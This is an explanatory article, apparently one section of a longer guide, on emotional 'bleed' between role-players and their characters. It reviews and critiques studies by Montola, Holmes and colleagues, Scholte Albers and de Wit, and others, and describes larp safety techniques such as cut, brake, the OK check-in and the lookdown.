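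The attackers' players must keep eye contact with the victim's player while they describe the rape, and they may not hesitate, pause or repeat themselves. Eye contact makes it hard to forget that a real person is listening. One attacker's player told Montola that the reactions of the other player, as distinct from the character, had added significantly to his own emotions. The ban on pauses leaves players no time to soften a sentence or make a joke. Petra needed such a pause to think of the cellar and the bishop. The ban also makes players run out of ideas, and another player felt inadequate for not coming up with more, on top of his disgust at what he had already said.

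*The Journey* produces bleed by making its players feel helpless. They receive instructions for each of the 26 scenes, so they decide how and why things happen but can't save the daughter. The mother and her player are both powerless, which should make their feelings similar. One person who played the mother said she had never wanted so strongly to change things.

In *The Asylum Seekers Larp*, Bjørkelo and Jørgensen (2018) used physical means to put players in their characters' position. The players of asylum seekers waited barefoot in a room with too few chairs, and knew too little about their own characters to answer the officials' questions. One player forgot his character's name during an interview and thought he had never been so nervous in his life, even though the larp was not a 360-degree illusion, since real applicants don't arrive barefoot. The officials could admit only three people.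 One official was meant to be sympathetic, but her player, who considered herself tolerant, ended up convinced that everyone was lying.

These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested the methods one at a time. The players' reactions may come mostly from the subject matter, since describing a rape to someone would upset most people in any format. A researcher could run the same scene with and without eye contact and compare the reactions.

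### Enough alibi, less protection

Montola describes bleed design as a balancing act. Without the alibi that they are only playing a character, few people would agree to say what their characters say. But players who felt fully protected by the game could say it and feel very little. The designers therefore try to keep the alibi while removing some of the protection.

In Wrigstad's game, most of the alibi comes from the rules. A player can't blame what he says on his character's personality, because the character hardly has one. He can say that the booklet's rules didn't allow him to stop talking. That should satisfy the other players, who have read the same booklet, but it is less likely to satisfy him, because he still chose what to say.

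A game can be too mild or too intense for its players. Two players of Wrigstad's game were disappointed that it was less intense than they had expected, while a player of *The Journey* had to keep taking short breaks to get his breath back.

### What fifteen players told Montola

Montola interviewed fifteen players he found through conventions in Norway, Denmark and Sweden in 2009 and 2010. Ten had played Wrigstad's game, three as victims and seven as attackers. He had tried to reach everyone he could who had played it. The other five had played the man or the mother in *The Journey*, and he chose them because he thought those roles were the most likely to produce positive negative experiences. The players were typically about 30 and had often role-played for ten to twenty years. Eleven had played the game within a week before the interview, and four more than a year before.

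Most of them had reacted physically. One was still shaking at lunch after the game, and another, who played the mother, almost vomited. A scene of fifteen or twenty minutes felt like hours to one man. Some of those who played victims and some who played attackers reported sexual arousal, which one described as against their will and out of place. Another man had seen others shake and waited to start shaking himself, but never did.

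Most players felt close to at least some of the others afterwards, including people who had played their enemies. One person who played a victim felt much closer to the other two players without having learned anything more about them. In both games, though, a few players had bad feelings towards someone who had played an antagonist, and the feelings lasted at least a few days. One player of the man in *The Journey* had been afraid to look the stranger in the face. He said he was still somehow afraid of the stranger's player long after the game.

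Almost everyone was glad to have played, though they didn't call it fun. Many said they had learned something about peer pressure, powerlessness or themselves. One person felt that Wrigstad's game had helped them think about a real occasion when someone had pressured them into sex. Many were wary of claiming they now understood rape, and none regretted playing that game.

The player who feared the stranger had a bad experience. He cried a lot, thought about walking out, and hated *The Journey* afterwards. The other interviewee who had played the man called it a brilliant game but could have done without it, and he wasn't sure he wanted to put his friends through it. In another session, the man's player quit early and the game master took over the role. These problems all involve the same character. Montola suggests that players loathed the man's inaction and found it hard to understand, and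 a player who can neither respect his character nor change what the character does has little left to enjoy.

The unhappy player stayed, possibly out of respect for the others, who were playing very well. Other players felt that they owed each other an intense experience, or wanted the relief of reaching the end. One player thought that stopping would have made him face his conflicting feelings sooner and more strongly. In one session of Wrigstad's game, the victim's player decided that the rape had been too short to be horrible enough, and made one attacker continue by using a rule that lets the victim's player dictate what the attackers feel. That attacker's player later said, in a joint interview with the victim's player, that he had sincerely hated it. Because players have so many reasons to continue, staying is weak evidence that a player is all right, and Montola considered stop words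 an unreliable safeguard in these games.

### How much the praise proves

Montola's interviews show that some veteran role-players can go through such games and value them, but not how a newcomer would react. People who found the booklet for Wrigstad's game repellent never played it, and people who dislike this kind of role-playing are unlikely to travel to conventions known for it. One very bad experience among five players of *The Journey* is also too little evidence to estimate how often such experiences occur, especially as Montola had picked the roles he expected to be most intense.

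Montola also did no long-term follow-up, and he says he can't judge whether the games are psychologically safe. The four people who had played over a year earlier gave him some idea of how the memory lasts, but nobody had examined them before or just after they played. For comparison, he cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people believed they were giving a stranger painful electric shocks. Afterwards, 84 per cent said they were glad or very glad to have taken part. A medical examiner later interviewed forty of them and found no signs of trauma.

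The examiner's interviews are more reassuring than the 84 per cent figure, because people can be glad of an experience that harmed them. Someone who chose to do something dreadful for two hours has a strong motive to decide it was worthwhile. If Montola is right that the players' discomfort is cognitive dissonance, that dissonance could also lead them to praise the game.

*Ground Zero* and Montola's games suggest that designers don't need elaborate surroundings to make players cry or shake, but the surroundings may affect which feelings players have. In the shelter, the players were mostly frightened when their characters were, which is direct bleed. In Wrigstad's game, some were disgusted by their own inventions, which is indirect bleed. Neither researcher measured how strong the feelings were, so nobody can say which approach moves players more.

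### What players knew beforehand

Some people object to making a game about rape at all. The players whom Montola interviewed thought that laughing about it would have been worse, and one who had played a victim believed the real ethical problem was refusing to deal with such subjects. But these are the views of people who chose to play, and the people whose suffering a game depicts also have a stake in it. Bjørkelo and Jørgensen consulted an immigration official and a human rights worker but no former asylum seekers. They regard this omission as a minor ethical issue, which seems too lenient for a game meant to give players some insight into what asylum seekers go through.

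The two games in Montola's study also differ in how well players could consent. Everyone who plays Wrigstad's game has to read the whole booklet first. Wrigstad told Montola that a group of women once asked him to run it, then spent two hours talking themselves out of playing. He thought pushing them would be unethical. They went on talking about rape and sexual pressure all night, and he considered this probably the most successful run of the game.

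Players of *The Journey*, by contrast, found out what it was about while playing. The game with the more shocking premise therefore had the better-informed players, and the plainly bad experience came from *The Journey*. With so few players, this may be a coincidence. People also can't learn from a booklet how they will react, but reading one lets them say no before anyone is depending on them to finish the scene.

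A warning need not spoil the effect. Wrigstad himself argues that secrets are bad for most role-playing games, and that players who know the ending can still be surprised by how they reach it. Jokinen and Virtanen warned their players that *Ground Zero* would be distressing. Bjørkelo and Jørgensen had all sixteen of their players sign a form saying that the game would be uncomfortable. The players still found it so, and the researchers thought that expecting discomfort made people feel it more easily. Axelzon's game would probably still have been harrowing if the man's player had been told in advance that he would have to watch the others suffer and do nothing.

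## What have studies measured about bleed and identity?

Montola relied on interviews, but two groups of researchers have since written scored questionnaires for players and tried to find out who scores high and why.

### Putting a number on bleed

Holmes and colleagues wrote sixteen statements to measure "cognitive permeation", which they treat as closely related to bleed. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Half of the statements concern the player's influence on the character, such as the player's moral views affecting the character's decisions. The other half concern the character's influence on the player, such as "My character's successes are my successes."

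Scholte Albers and de Wit wrote their own eighteen statements, nine about bleed-in and nine about bleed-out, before they knew about this scale. Cronbach's alpha measures whether such statements belong together, and it is close to 1 when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the rest. The bleed-out statements reached 0.88, which is good. The bleed-in statements reached only 0.66, and Scholte Albers and de Wit call this half of their scale questionable.

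The wording of the bleed-in statements suggests why. One is that a bad mood before a session often affects the character, which is clearly bleed-in. Another is that the player is grateful when others make clear which actions are their character's and which are their own. A careful player who never brought a grudge into a game could fully agree with the second statement.

Statements can also fit together well and still measure the wrong thing. Both scales include a statement that the character has helped the player develop social skills. A player who agrees is reporting a belief about her skills, and neither group of researchers tested the actual skills. In the first study by Holmes and colleagues, people responded to this statement after sitting alone at a computer for a session meant to take half an hour.

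Holmes and colleagues combine player-to-character and character-to-player bleed into a single score. In their second study, the answers roughly separated into these two groups, but the two-group model fitted the data poorly, so they kept the single score. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a player who gives a barbarian her own conscience can score the same as one who brings the barbarian's courage into her own life.

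### Feeling at one with a character

Holmes and colleagues examined whether permeation is associated with "identity fusion", a gut feeling of being one with somebody or something else. Psychologists developed the idea to study people's bonds with groups, such as their family or country. They measure it with seven statements, or with two circles that represent the person and the group, where more overlap means stronger fusion. In this study, the second circle represented the character.

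Eighty people took part in the first study, most of them through a website that pays people to answer surveys. Twenty-five had never played a tabletop role-playing game, and only ten had more than average experience. Each created a *Dungeons & Dragons* character and wrote down what the character would do in five moral dilemmas. In one of the milder dilemmas, the character is hungry and on the way to fight a witch, and meets a wounded owlbear (a bear with an owl's face) with its young hiding behind it. Others involved slavery or killing a baby.

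People with higher permeation scores felt more fused with their characters. Each extra point of permeation was associated with an increase of almost 0.9 points on the seven-point fusion scale, after the researchers controlled for age, gender, experience, enjoyment and engagement. None of these other factors predicted fusion.

The link is strong, but the two questionnaires measure much the same thing. A player who says her character's successes are her own has nearly said that she feels at one with the character. Holmes and colleagues concede that they assumed the two were distinct. Participants also filled in both questionnaires at the end, so the study can't show which feeling came first.

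For the second study, Holmes and colleagues published their main analysis plan in advance and measured fusion before and after the dilemmas. The 263 participants built a character in the survey and took it through six dilemmas that formed a loose story. Their average fusion score rose from 4.34 to 4.59 out of 7. The overlap between the circles, which they could now drag on screen, rose from 51 to 53 per cent.

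Both increases were statistically significant, so chance alone probably doesn't explain them, but they were very small. A quarter of a point is about a fifth of the typical spread in participants' scores. Participants already felt most of their closeness to the character when they had just invented him.

Holmes and colleagues then looked for whatever predicted fusion after the dilemmas, taking into account how fused people had felt before them.

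| Possible predictor | Predicted fusion on the statements | Predicted fusion on the circles |
|---|---|---|
| Permeation | Yes | Yes |
| Moral overlap: "my answers reflected my own morals too" | Yes | Yes |
| Finding the dilemmas engaging and enjoyable | Yes | No |
| Finding them upsetting, disturbing or difficult | No | No |
| Positive or negative feelings | No | No |
| Age, gender, role-playing experience | No | No |

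Of these, permeation had the strongest association with fusion, though it was weaker than in the first study. With earlier fusion held constant, each additional point of permeation was associated with a 0.38-point increase in fusion as measured by the statements. Permeation was higher among people who found the dilemmas engaging or unpleasant, and especially among those who had answered according to their own morals.

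The researchers had expected strong feelings to matter because painful shared experiences often bind people to groups. They suggest that the dilemmas may not have been upsetting enough. This is plausible because Montola's players had to say terrible things to another person's face, whereas these participants typed their answers alone.

The study had no control group, so it can't show that making moral choices for the character caused the increase. People may feel closer to a character just because they have spent more time on him, or may answer differently when they see the same questions again. A control group could have spent the same half hour describing the character's house and horse. If their fusion had risen just as much, the increase would not have depended on the dilemmas.

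When the two circles move closer together, it may also be the character who has changed, not the player. Holmes and colleagues conclude that the imaginary character affected the player's real identity. But a participant in the first study, who had planned a barbarian called Timmus with "an insatiable bloodlust", found that Timmus was empathetic and sensitive, and added, "I suspect this is me rather than my character". Timmus had become more like his player, which is bleed-in and could increase fusion without changing the player at all. The importance of moral overlap fits this explanation at least as well as it fits Holmes and colleagues' conclusion.

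Nobody in either study had a game master or fellow players, so the researchers left out the four statements about relationships. The results therefore provide little evidence about somebody like Petra, who might play Sir Odo with the same friends for two years. But the sample has an advantage over interviews with devoted larpers. Nearly half of the people in the second study had never played such a game, so few of them can have expected to bleed.

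### Characters like and unlike their players

Scholte Albers and de Wit studied forty-two active *Dungeons & Dragons* players from online communities that have no fixed groups. Members join short adventures in a shared world, may take turns as game master, and can role-play by text between adventures.

Before creating a character, each player took a popular online personality test that sorts people into types such as "INTJ". Scholte Albers and de Wit acknowledge that scholars largely reject such tests, and used it only to suggest traits. They randomly assigned each player to create one of three kinds of character. Eighteen players gave their character at least one of their own strengths and one of their weaknesses. Thirteen made an idealised character by turning one of their weaknesses into a strength. Eleven took traits from the opposite of their type, with every letter reversed.

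They played these characters for three months and then answered the bleed questionnaire once. These are the average scores on a five-point scale:

| Character | Players | Bleed-in | Bleed-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the player | 18 | 3.07 | 2.78 |
| Ideal | 13 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Opposite | 11 | 3.22 | 3.49 |

Scholte Albers and de Wit first compared bleed-in and bleed-out scores within each group. Players with similar characters reported significantly more bleed-in than bleed-out. The ideal group showed no significant difference, as the researchers had predicted. They had also predicted more bleed-out than bleed-in for opposite characters, but that difference was not significant either. With eleven players in that group, only a large difference would have been significant. The researchers had calculated that the test needed forty-one people, but the groups had eighteen, thirteen and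 eleven.

Bleed-out was lowest for similar characters, higher for ideal ones and highest for opposite ones. This trend was significant and accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation in bleed-out. The paper's discussion gives 41.2 per cent, but that figure comes from a separate analysis of immersion. The calculation treats the three kinds of character as equally spaced, although an ideal self isn't obviously halfway between a similar self and an opposite one. Bleed-in hardly differed between the groups.

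Players whose characters resembled them (the first row) had the lowest bleed-in score of the three groups. Their bleed-in exceeded their bleed-out only because their bleed-out was so low. The difference does not show that people put more of themselves into a character who resembles them.

The editorial in *Issue 17* of the International Journal of Role-Playing, where the paper appeared, misreports its results. It says a similar character increases bleed "on all fronts", but the group with similar characters scored lowest on both measures. It also says an opposite character's traits show up in the player "but not vice versa", which the test on eleven players doesn't support.

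Comparing bleed-in with bleed-out is doubtful because the two scores come from different statements, and one set may be easier to agree with. The comparison between groups avoids this problem, since everyone answered the same bleed-out statements and was randomly assigned a kind of character. This result is the more interesting of the two, but it is small and needs repeating with more players.

If this result holds up, playing an opposite character may produce more bleed. One player in that group thought the experience had helped with self-confidence, "Even if I did not like the process". But bleed may also be easier to notice when the character is very different from the player, as Hugaas's perception threshold would suggest. If Ida had played a dockworker who stood and talked exactly as she does, she could hardly have noticed his posture in herself on Monday. The questionnaire can't separate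 these explanations, because players would report more bleed under either.

Holmes and colleagues also had players rate themselves and their characters on personality and moral identity. People whose characters were morally closer to them tended to feel more fused. But the distance between player and character did not help predict fusion once the researchers took the other predictors into account.

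The two findings needn't conflict, because feeling close to a character is different from being changed by one. A player in the opposite group described the character as "more of a friend than a part of myself", and people do pick up habits from their friends. Also, no one checked whether the characters stayed similar or opposite over the three months. A character could have turned gentle in that time, as Timmus did.

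### Immersion and hours played

In the same study, players who reported more immersion also reported more bleed. Immersion accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in bleed-out and 17 per cent of the variation in bleed-in. Scholte Albers and de Wit think immersion causes bleed partly by increasing "self-presence", the sense that what happens to the character is happening to oneself.

But their measures overlap here too. The self-presence questionnaire asks how happy players feel when happy events happen to their character, and the bleed-out questionnaire asks whether they notice themselves getting happier when their character is happy. A player who smiles when her wizard gets married will score on both, so a single reaction will add to the measured link between immersion and bleed-out. That link is probably real, since a bored player has few feelings to carry out of the game, but 41 per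 cent may well exaggerate it.

The number of hours people had spent in character did not predict bleed in either direction. The researchers conclude that bleed depends more on willingness to immerse oneself in and identify with the character than on time. This conclusion is too strong, because they added hours to an analysis that already included immersion, so they were in effect comparing equally immersed players. If long play makes people more immersed, and immersion makes them bleed, this method would hide the effect of time. They also asked about bleed only once, so they couldn't see whether it had grown between the first month and the third.

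The data make it less likely that hours of play matter much by themselves. A player who checked his phone throughout a two-year campaign may experience less bleed than Ida did after one weekend.

### Going home from the same larp

Averages do little to explain why one player cries for a week after a larp while another soon forgets it. Two marketing researchers studied this through ethnography, which relies on taking part and observing. One played in four larps in Italy and Spain between 2016 and 2019. The pair interviewed players, read participants' online posts, and had seven people keep a diary for the week after one of the events.

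They noticed that players can have trouble leaving the larp's world as well as their character. One of the larps reversed traditional gender roles, so that women opened doors for men. Afterwards, a man and a woman reached a door at the same time, and each waited for the other to open it. The day after a larp set in a Wild West theme park full of robots, a street sign blew over with a bang outside a café, and several players reached for guns they were no longer wearing. These examples are small but unusually good, because the players acted before they had time to think about bleed.

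The researchers describe four ways of returning from a larp:

- **Absent:** The player has little or no bleed. One woman found her character so uncomplicated that when the character died, she cheerfully said goodbye and that was that.
- **Compensatory:** The player misses the larp and goes back to its world by other means. Players of the robot larp watched the television series behind it or played the mobile game.
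- **Cathartic:** The larp clashes with something in the player's life, and the player works through it by writing, talking and thinking. One man's character had to watch his sister being raped, which brought back the real rape of a friend decades earlier. He told his boss not to expect much work from him that week, and by the fourth and fifth days he could begin to think about what had happened.
- **Delayed:** The bleed is so strong that the player avoids anything to do with the larp for a long time. One woman's character had problems much like her own. About a year later she left an abusive relationship, and she believed the larp had started the process.

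According to the researchers, bleed grows stronger the more the larp clashes with the player's ordinary life. A financial consultant who finds his job dreary will find it harder to leave behind the role of a leader with magical powers than one who enjoys his work. This would explain why the same event affects players so differently afterward, which neither questionnaire study tried to explain.

However, the researchers judged both the clash and the bleed from what the same people told them afterwards. Someone who is miserable after a larp is likely to look for a reason in their job, and will probably find one. A fairer test would be to ask players about their work and relationships a month before the larp, predict from their answers who will bleed most, and then check the prediction.

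The diaries are less vulnerable to faulty memory than most evidence about bleed, and the researchers spoke to eight of the players again two or four years later. But we can't tell from the study how many players follow each of the four paths, and the researchers rarely saw the delayed one. The woman who left her partner knows best what the larp meant to her, but nobody, including her, can know whether she would have left him without it.

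### Explanations from the brain

In *Bleed-out on the Brain*, Leonard and Thurman draw on experiments from other areas of psychology to form hypotheses about what might cause bleed-out between players. They collected no data from role-players.

For affection, they point to oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding that the body may release under stress. In a 2005 experiment, men who had inhaled it became more willing to trust other people. Players who survive a frightening battle together might come to trust each other as well as each other's characters. For hostility, they point to an experiment in which people played a computer ball-tossing game until the other players, who were really a program, stopped throwing them the ball. Being excluded increased activity in a brain region that also responds to the distress of physical pain. A player whose character is shunned all weekend might have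 a similar reaction and become aggressive or withdrawn.

Leonard and Thurman add that people have to interpret such reactions and can misinterpret them. In a 1974 study, men who met a female researcher on a rickety bridge were more likely to phone her later than men who met her on a safe one. The experimenters thought the men on the rickety bridge had mistaken fear for attraction. Ida might have made the same mistake during the strike, when her heart was pounding and Jonas was standing next to her.

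This last hypothesis is the most useful because larpers could test it. If it is right, players should often become attracted to whoever was beside them in the frightening scenes, even when their characters had no romance. Fear mistaken for attraction can't be the main cause if players fall only for people whose characters loved theirs.

The hormone hypothesis has weaker support. A larger experiment in 2020, which included one of the original researchers, did not find that inhaled oxytocin made people more trusting overall. A brief burst of brain activity during a ball game in a scanner is also very different from a grudge that lasts until the next larp.

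Leonard and Thurman hypothesise that players need self-control to keep a character's reactions separate from their own, and that people have a limited supply of it. Making decisions, hiding feelings and keeping up appearances all use it up. Larpers do these things all day, so by evening they should have less self-control left to hold back bleed. Leonard and Thurman therefore suggest that organisers offer snacks, sugary drinks, meditation and small surprise gifts in a quiet room.

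Ego depletion, the idea that self-control gets used up, was for years one of psychology's best-known findings. In 2016, twenty-three laboratories tested it together on more than two thousand people and found an effect close to zero. A second large test in 2021 found an effect that was hardly any larger. It was led by Kathleen Vohs, whose earlier experiments Leonard and Thurman rely on. The effect may exist in some form, but it is too weak to base a theory of bleed on. The same problem applies to Scholte Albers and de Wit's suggestion that playing an opposite character uses up the effort a player needs to keep the character separate.

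Tired players may still find it harder to tell their own feelings from their character's, as Cariad Lloyd did halfway through her 53-hour show. Organisers have many other reasons to provide snacks, but Leonard and Thurman's remark that catching up on sleep may not restore self-control calls for more caution. It comes from the same line of research and is not a good reason to keep players awake.

### From questionnaires to lasting change

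Some questions about bleed need self-report. For example, the best way to learn whether a player still feels her character's grief days after a game is to ask her then. Her own account is much less reliable on whether her posture has changed, whether she has become braver, or what caused either change.

In *Utilizing Psychophysiological Measures in Role-playing Studies*, Juvrud recommends adding physiological measurements to the interviews and observation that role-playing researchers usually rely on. Small electrodes on the fingers can detect changes in sweating, which increases when people are emotionally aroused. Other devices record heart rate or track where a player is looking, and some are light enough to wear in a larp. Juvrud explains the methods and how they might be used, but does not report an experiment on bleed.

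Sweat shows that a person is aroused, but not why. In the Dark Poetry Café, a sensor couldn't have distinguished the customer's outrage from the player's delight. According to *A review of the use of psychophysiological methods in game research* (2011), the best results also require controlled experiments and large enough samples, which are hard to arrange in a live-action game.

Researchers could measure bleed-out after the game, away from the castle. A week after the court larp, they could play the woman recordings of several men from the larp reading a weather forecast. If she sweated more at the voice of the man who had played the chancellor than at the others, and had not done so before the larp, something from it would have stayed with her, whether or not she called it bleed. That might be anger at what he had chosen to say, so the researchers would still have a reason to talk to her.

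Comparing larpers with people at a chess tournament might show that a larp had changed its players, but not that their characters were responsible or that the change would last. The organisers of Ida's larp could instead draw lots to make half of the players strike leaders and the other half timid clerks in the harbour office. Both groups would have the same food, short nights and company. Researchers could film each player in a staged disagreement a month before the larp, a week after it and six months after it, and ask people who didn't know the roles to judge how firmly each player stood their ground. If the strike leaders became firmer than the clerks and were still firmer after six months, the character would be the likely cause. If both groups changed equally, Ida's new posture might have come from spending a weekend among friendly people.

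## How do larpers slow, stop or leave a scene?

Larpers may have only a few seconds to work out whether the game has upset someone else in the scene.

In Petra's larp, her character, Sir Odo, has had the captured raider locked in the cellar overnight. On Saturday morning the bishop, played by Marta, comes down to question him. Oskar, who plays the raider, sits on a stool with a rope wound loosely around his wrists, and Petra guards the door. Marta shouts for ten minutes about what hanging does to a man, and Oskar starts to cry. He may still be acting, or he may have stopped some time ago.

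### Cut and brake

Nordic larpers have used stop words since the 1990s, according to *Rhetorics and mechanics of player safety in the Nordic-American larp discourse* (Mochocki, 2020). The usual pair is "cut" and "brake". *Instructions to Play* (2016) defines both words for Halat hisar, a larp about a university under military occupation. When anyone says "cut", the scene ends, and the players drop character and discuss what happened. "Brake" means "this far, but not further", or sometimes "one step back, please", and the story goes on.

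A player can slow a scene by working the word "brake" into something their character says. If an officer orders a prisoner to strip to her underwear, her player can say, "Please, brake, I can't do it," and the officer drops the demand. If she says it while an interrogator is pushing her face down on a table, his player loosens his grip or carries on without touching her. Whoever hears the word has to work out how to ease the scene. The organisers want people to call "cut" to stop a scene at the slightest need, and mention a player who did so after a cook made some discouraging remarks.

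Larps differ in what happens after a cut. New World Magischola, a larp about a North American school of magic, ran four times in 2016 with about 160 players each time. *Safety and Calibration LARP Mechanics* (Jesswein, 2022) republishes an account of the larp's rules by Maury Brown, one of its designers. When a player calls a cut, everyone within hearing stops and someone asks what the caller needs, but nobody asks why they called the cut. The caller then leaves, returns to a milder scene or goes to a quiet room, while the others resume play.

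The ban on questions protects Oskar if he has a private reason for hating talk of hanging. But Marta still needs to know that the problem is the talk of hanging, not the shouting. Koljonen suggests a sensible compromise for the tap-out, a related signal in which a player taps a co-player's arm twice. The player who taps can say what should change without saying why.

"Brake" sounds like "break", which people may take to mean "stop". An essay from By Night Studios spells it "break" while describing a signal for slowing down. Brown's team replaced "brake" with "largo", a musical term for "slow". Players who hear it take a step back to show they have understood, and tone the scene down. Jason Morningstar, the designer of *Ghost Court*, tried "largo", then switched to "slow down" for short larps with beginners. Morningstar admits in *are you crying for real or just pretending* that a character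 might say those words by chance, but thinks it matters more that nobody forgets them. Big Bad Con's *Safety and Calibration tools* pairs "brake" with a gesture, both hands held up with the palms out, which helps in a noisy room.

### A question with three answers

Marta can ask about Oskar's tears without stopping the scene. In the OK check-in, she catches his eye and makes a ring with her thumb and forefinger. If he gives a thumbs up, she carries on. If he gives a thumbs down, or holds his hand flat to show that he isn't sure, she helps him leave. Koljonen and her colleagues gave players at one larp the line "can I walk you to the off-game room" for this moment.

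Some American larpers were using the OK sign by 2009 or 2010, and Koljonen thinks they probably took it from scuba diving. Brown, Sarah Lynne Bowman and Harrison Greene added the flat hand for New World Magischola. In one earlier version, a player who was fine returned the OK sign, which people can do as automatically as they return a wave. Choosing among three answers makes Oskar think about how he feels. Some players called the flat hand redundant, since it leads to the same help as a thumbs down. The designers kept it because many people who would never admit to being in distress will admit to feeling so-so.

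During the last two runs, players began to give a thumbs down without being asked, and the designers adopted this too. Players could also flash the OK sign unprompted to show that their sobbing was only acting.

Mochocki reports that many American players thought the check-in harmed immersion. A player enjoying the role of an abused prisoner may not want the guard to ask if everything is all right. The loss of immersion is real but small, and Marta may already have lost hers by worrying about Oskar. A more practical problem is that the sign requires a free hand and a clear view, and Oskar is sitting in a dark cellar with a rope around his wrists. Koljonen calls the sign "entirely useless" in chaotic scenes where many people act at once.

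### Leaving without a reason

"The door is always open" means that anyone may leave a larp at any time, for any reason. Morningstar credits the phrase to Eirik Fatland, who in 2013 paired it with a rule against questioning people who leave. Morningstar writes that players who need the toilet should go, even if everyone is pretending to be locked inside a nuclear reactor.

Oskar can leave the cellar even though the raider he plays can't. But if he just walks to the door, Petra will think the raider is escaping and grab him. Koljonen writes that players must be able to leave physically, socially and within the story.

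Oskar uses the lookdown to get past the guard. He raises a flat hand to his brow as if shading his eyes, looks down and walks out. The others keep playing and don't stop him, follow him or comment. Without the gesture they might well follow, because players usually treat a character storming out in tears as an invitation to play. Koljonen and another designer, Trine Lise Lindahl, came up with the lookdown in an Oslo bar in the spring of 2016, and it got its name at New World Magischola a few weeks later.

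Players there soon began making the gesture when they arrived late for class, and everyone acted as if they had been there all along. Koljonen had never thought of this use. Some players had been so anxious about arriving late that they hid in their dormitories. Koljonen would have welcomed a detention as a source of new plots, but only because she trusted her fellow players not to use it to shut her out of the game. Many of the Magischola players came from competitive larps, where they had learned not to trust other players in this way. Koljonen calls such unspoken assumptions "play culture", and they are the main reason she thinks nobody can copy a technique unchanged from one larp to another.

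Organisers can also write exits into the story. In *Conscience*, a 2018 larp in Spain, people playing androids could leave any situation by saying "battery low". At the court in *Inside Hamlet*, a Danish larp from 2015, it was normal for characters to get bored and wander off, even while the king was talking to them.

Players who leave a scene also need somewhere to go. *KAPO*, a harsh 2011 larp about a detention camp, had an off-game room with coffee, hugs and conversation, and players could return to the camp afterwards or quit. At New World Magischola, the walk to such a room could take half an hour, so the organisers added two school counsellors to the story, whom any character could plausibly ask to see. A player might begin in character, talking about a student's unhappy romance, and admit ten minutes later that they needed help themselves.

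### Messages the characters can't hear

A meta-technique passes information between players that their characters don't receive, without ending the fiction. Morningstar counts safety signals among them, but many are meant to make scenes more dramatic. By Night Studios suggests having game masters in animal masks whisper temptations to players of vampires. In Halat hisar, players can go to a separate room, the black box, to act out a character's memories or fears. They can also open a "monologue box" by drawing a square in the air around their face, say what their character is thinking, and draw the square again to close it.

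The monologue box can help in an interrogation. A prisoner's player who wants rougher treatment can open it and say, "I am lying to you." Oskar might say, "One more word about my mother and I'll tell her everything." The bishop doesn't hear this, but her player, Marta, learns that she should press the prisoner about his mother, and that Oskar probably has his tears under control.

### Practising before play

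Players learn the signals in a workshop before the larp. Koljonen thinks a signal that nobody has practised is worse than none, because it makes people feel safer than they are. She has players say together that "players are more important than larps". They also say "it's not about me", to prepare for somebody walking out on them. When someone states a limit, the other person answers "thank you". Players also practise with small complaints, such as whispering "you're standing on my foot".

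The workshops for New World Magischola lasted four hours, and Brown would have liked six. One player skipped them and quarrelled with several people in the first few hours of play. Brown blames the missed workshops. That is plausible, but players who skip compulsory workshops may also be more likely to quarrel in the first place.

Brown wanted the extra time mainly for practice in agreeing on limits, because players' agreements were often too vague. In Brown's example, a player agrees to physical role-play, expecting some pushing and shoving, and gets slapped in the face. Marta and Oskar could have agreed beforehand that she may shout and grip his shoulder but not touch his face, though they probably wouldn't have thought to discuss hanging.

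### In the cellar

Suppose Oskar's tears are real because the bishop's speech has reminded him of a death in his family. He could call "cut" to stop the scene, but he would rather not explain himself to the other two players. He could say, "Brake, my lady, no more about the rope," and Marta could have the bishop ask about stolen horses instead. He could also use the lookdown to leave and spend an hour with a cup of coffee.

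If he does none of these, Marta can make the OK sign. A thumbs up should only partly reassure her, because Koljonen warns that overwhelmed players may not notice what is wrong with them. If he still looks ill, she can lower her voice, or have the bishop send for water and leave him alone for a while.

Under Morningstar's rules, Petra can also say "slow down" on Oskar's behalf. Or she can steer the scene by having Sir Odo announce that the king wants the bishop upstairs at once. This works whether the tears are real or acted, and nobody has to say which. But if Oskar has been looking forward to this interrogation since Friday night, she could spoil it for him even if she means well, so it's better to ask him first if he can answer.

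### Why players stay silent

Oskar may know all the signals and still not use them. One man who had played an attacker in Wrigstad's game told Montola that "once you're in it, there is no way back", and that he had even stopped thinking about what was happening. A player that absorbed is unlikely to notice that he has reached a limit, and to use "brake" he would have to notice that he was approaching one.

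Some of Montola's other players continued because they felt a duty to each other or wanted to reach the end. Oskar may feel that he owes Marta a good scene, especially if she spent a week preparing the bishop's questions.

Stopping a game also attracts attention. Morningstar quotes a friend, Alex Roberts, who says that halting a game and having the whole room look at you is a nightmare for anyone with social anxiety. In Morningstar's experience, players rarely call "cut", but in larps with mock battles they readily call "hold" to stop play because of physical danger, perhaps because nobody takes stopping for an injury as criticism of the scene.

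Status also affects how free players feel to stop a scene. In *Philosophies of Psychological Safety in Analog Role-playing Game Discourses*, Bowman and Hugaas write that well-connected players may feel freer to use safety techniques, since they have more friends to back them up. Koljonen adds that many people, especially women and members of minorities, have learned that it is safer to put up with discomfort than to mention it. If Marta organises the larp and Oskar is a newcomer, he may worry that he won't be invited back if he stops a scene.

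A weekend without a "cut" is therefore weak evidence that players felt safe. Bowman and Hugaas point out that people who felt unsafe may have left without telling anyone, so a group can't learn much by asking its regular members either.

### Making it easier to stop

Designers have responded by making the signals easier to use. A lookdown interrupts nobody, and a player can tap a co-player's arm without speaking. Koljonen wants people to use the tap-out for trivial things, so that it comes naturally when something serious happens. This is also a good reason for the ban on asking why, because if only trauma justified a tap-out, anyone who used it would be revealing a trauma.

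Designers have also moved some of the responsibility from the distressed player to everyone else. Mochocki quotes a 2012 essay by the larper Järvelä, who called it irresponsible not to know your own limits. When the essay was reprinted two years later, Järvelä added that even experienced players often can't predict how they will react under stress. By 2017, players at a vampire larp convention in Berlin had to ask before starting any violence, intimacy or blood-drinking, and then agree on the details. Mochocki sees a steady shift of responsibility towards the person who starts a risky scene. Bowman and Hugaas, who took part in these debates, remember them as much messier.

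One objection to safety tools is that they depend on somebody refusing openly. The check-in partly addresses this objection by making Marta responsible for asking, but it still depends on her wanting to know, and Koebel didn't ask in *Far Verona*.

Having to ask can also affect whom people play with. At the Berlin run of *End of the Line*, a larp set in a vampire nightclub, European players found the required negotiations clumsy and mostly skipped them with people they trusted. Koljonen considers the system a failure for the mixed group because it encourages players to seek out friends instead of following the story.

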